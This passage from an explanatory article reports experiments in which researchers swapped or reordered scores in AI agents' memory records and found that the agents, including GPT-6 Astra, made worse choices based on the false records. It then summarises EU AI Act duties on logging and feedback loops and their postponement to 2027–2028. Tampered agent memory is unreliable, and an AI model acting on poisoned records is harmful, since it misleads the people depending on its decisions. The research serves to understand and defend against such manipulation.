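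Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests, so Xu and colleagues make two calls with each version of the memory. They then subtract the rate at which calls with the same memory disagree from the rate at which calls with different memories disagree. If those rates are 10 per cent and 40 per cent, the corrected difference is 30 percentage points.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways to select training examples for a classifier. Swapping the recorded scores between actions changed its decisions, with a corrected difference of 81 points, while moving intact action-score pairs did not change them. The model always chose the action with the highest average score in its records, even after a swap made those records false.

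The order of the records can still matter if the memory has limited space. Xu and colleagues tested a 16-entry memory that discards the oldest entries first. When they loaded the same events in a different order, different entries survived, and decisions changed with a corrected difference of 57 points. The average score fell only from 0.673 to 0.668, so a company that compared average performance before and after moving its data would hardly have noticed the change. A memory that stored averages was almost unaffected. An engineer who wants to reproduce a decision by an agent whose memory discards old entries therefore needs either the order in which the records arrived or a copy of the memory as the agent read it.

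False records can also mislead an agent that is still collecting data. In 48 tasks, an agent received the results of eight earlier trials, ran three new experiments and then submitted a machine-learning model. When Xu and colleagues swapped the earlier trials' scores, the average score on the final test fell from 0.618 to 0.359. With the same false scores, trying three random options and submitting the best one on record gave 0.443. The agent's new measurements were accurate, but the false scores influenced which options it measured, and three experiments were not enough to correct the error.

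The agent did better when fixing bugs in code. Swapping the scores changed its first choice in 60 per cent of cases but its final choice in only 17 per cent, perhaps because test results exposed many of the bad choices.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates both logs and feedback loops in systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 12, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it.

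These general requirements list the purposes of logging but do not specify data fields such as propensities, policy versions or random seeds. A log might therefore serve those purposes and still lack the detail an engineer needs to rerun a decision.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 text, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. On a plain reading, this could include a lender's system whose refusals determine which applicants' repayments it can later learn from. The article does not prescribe a method, such as a minimum amount of exploration.

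These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law covers.
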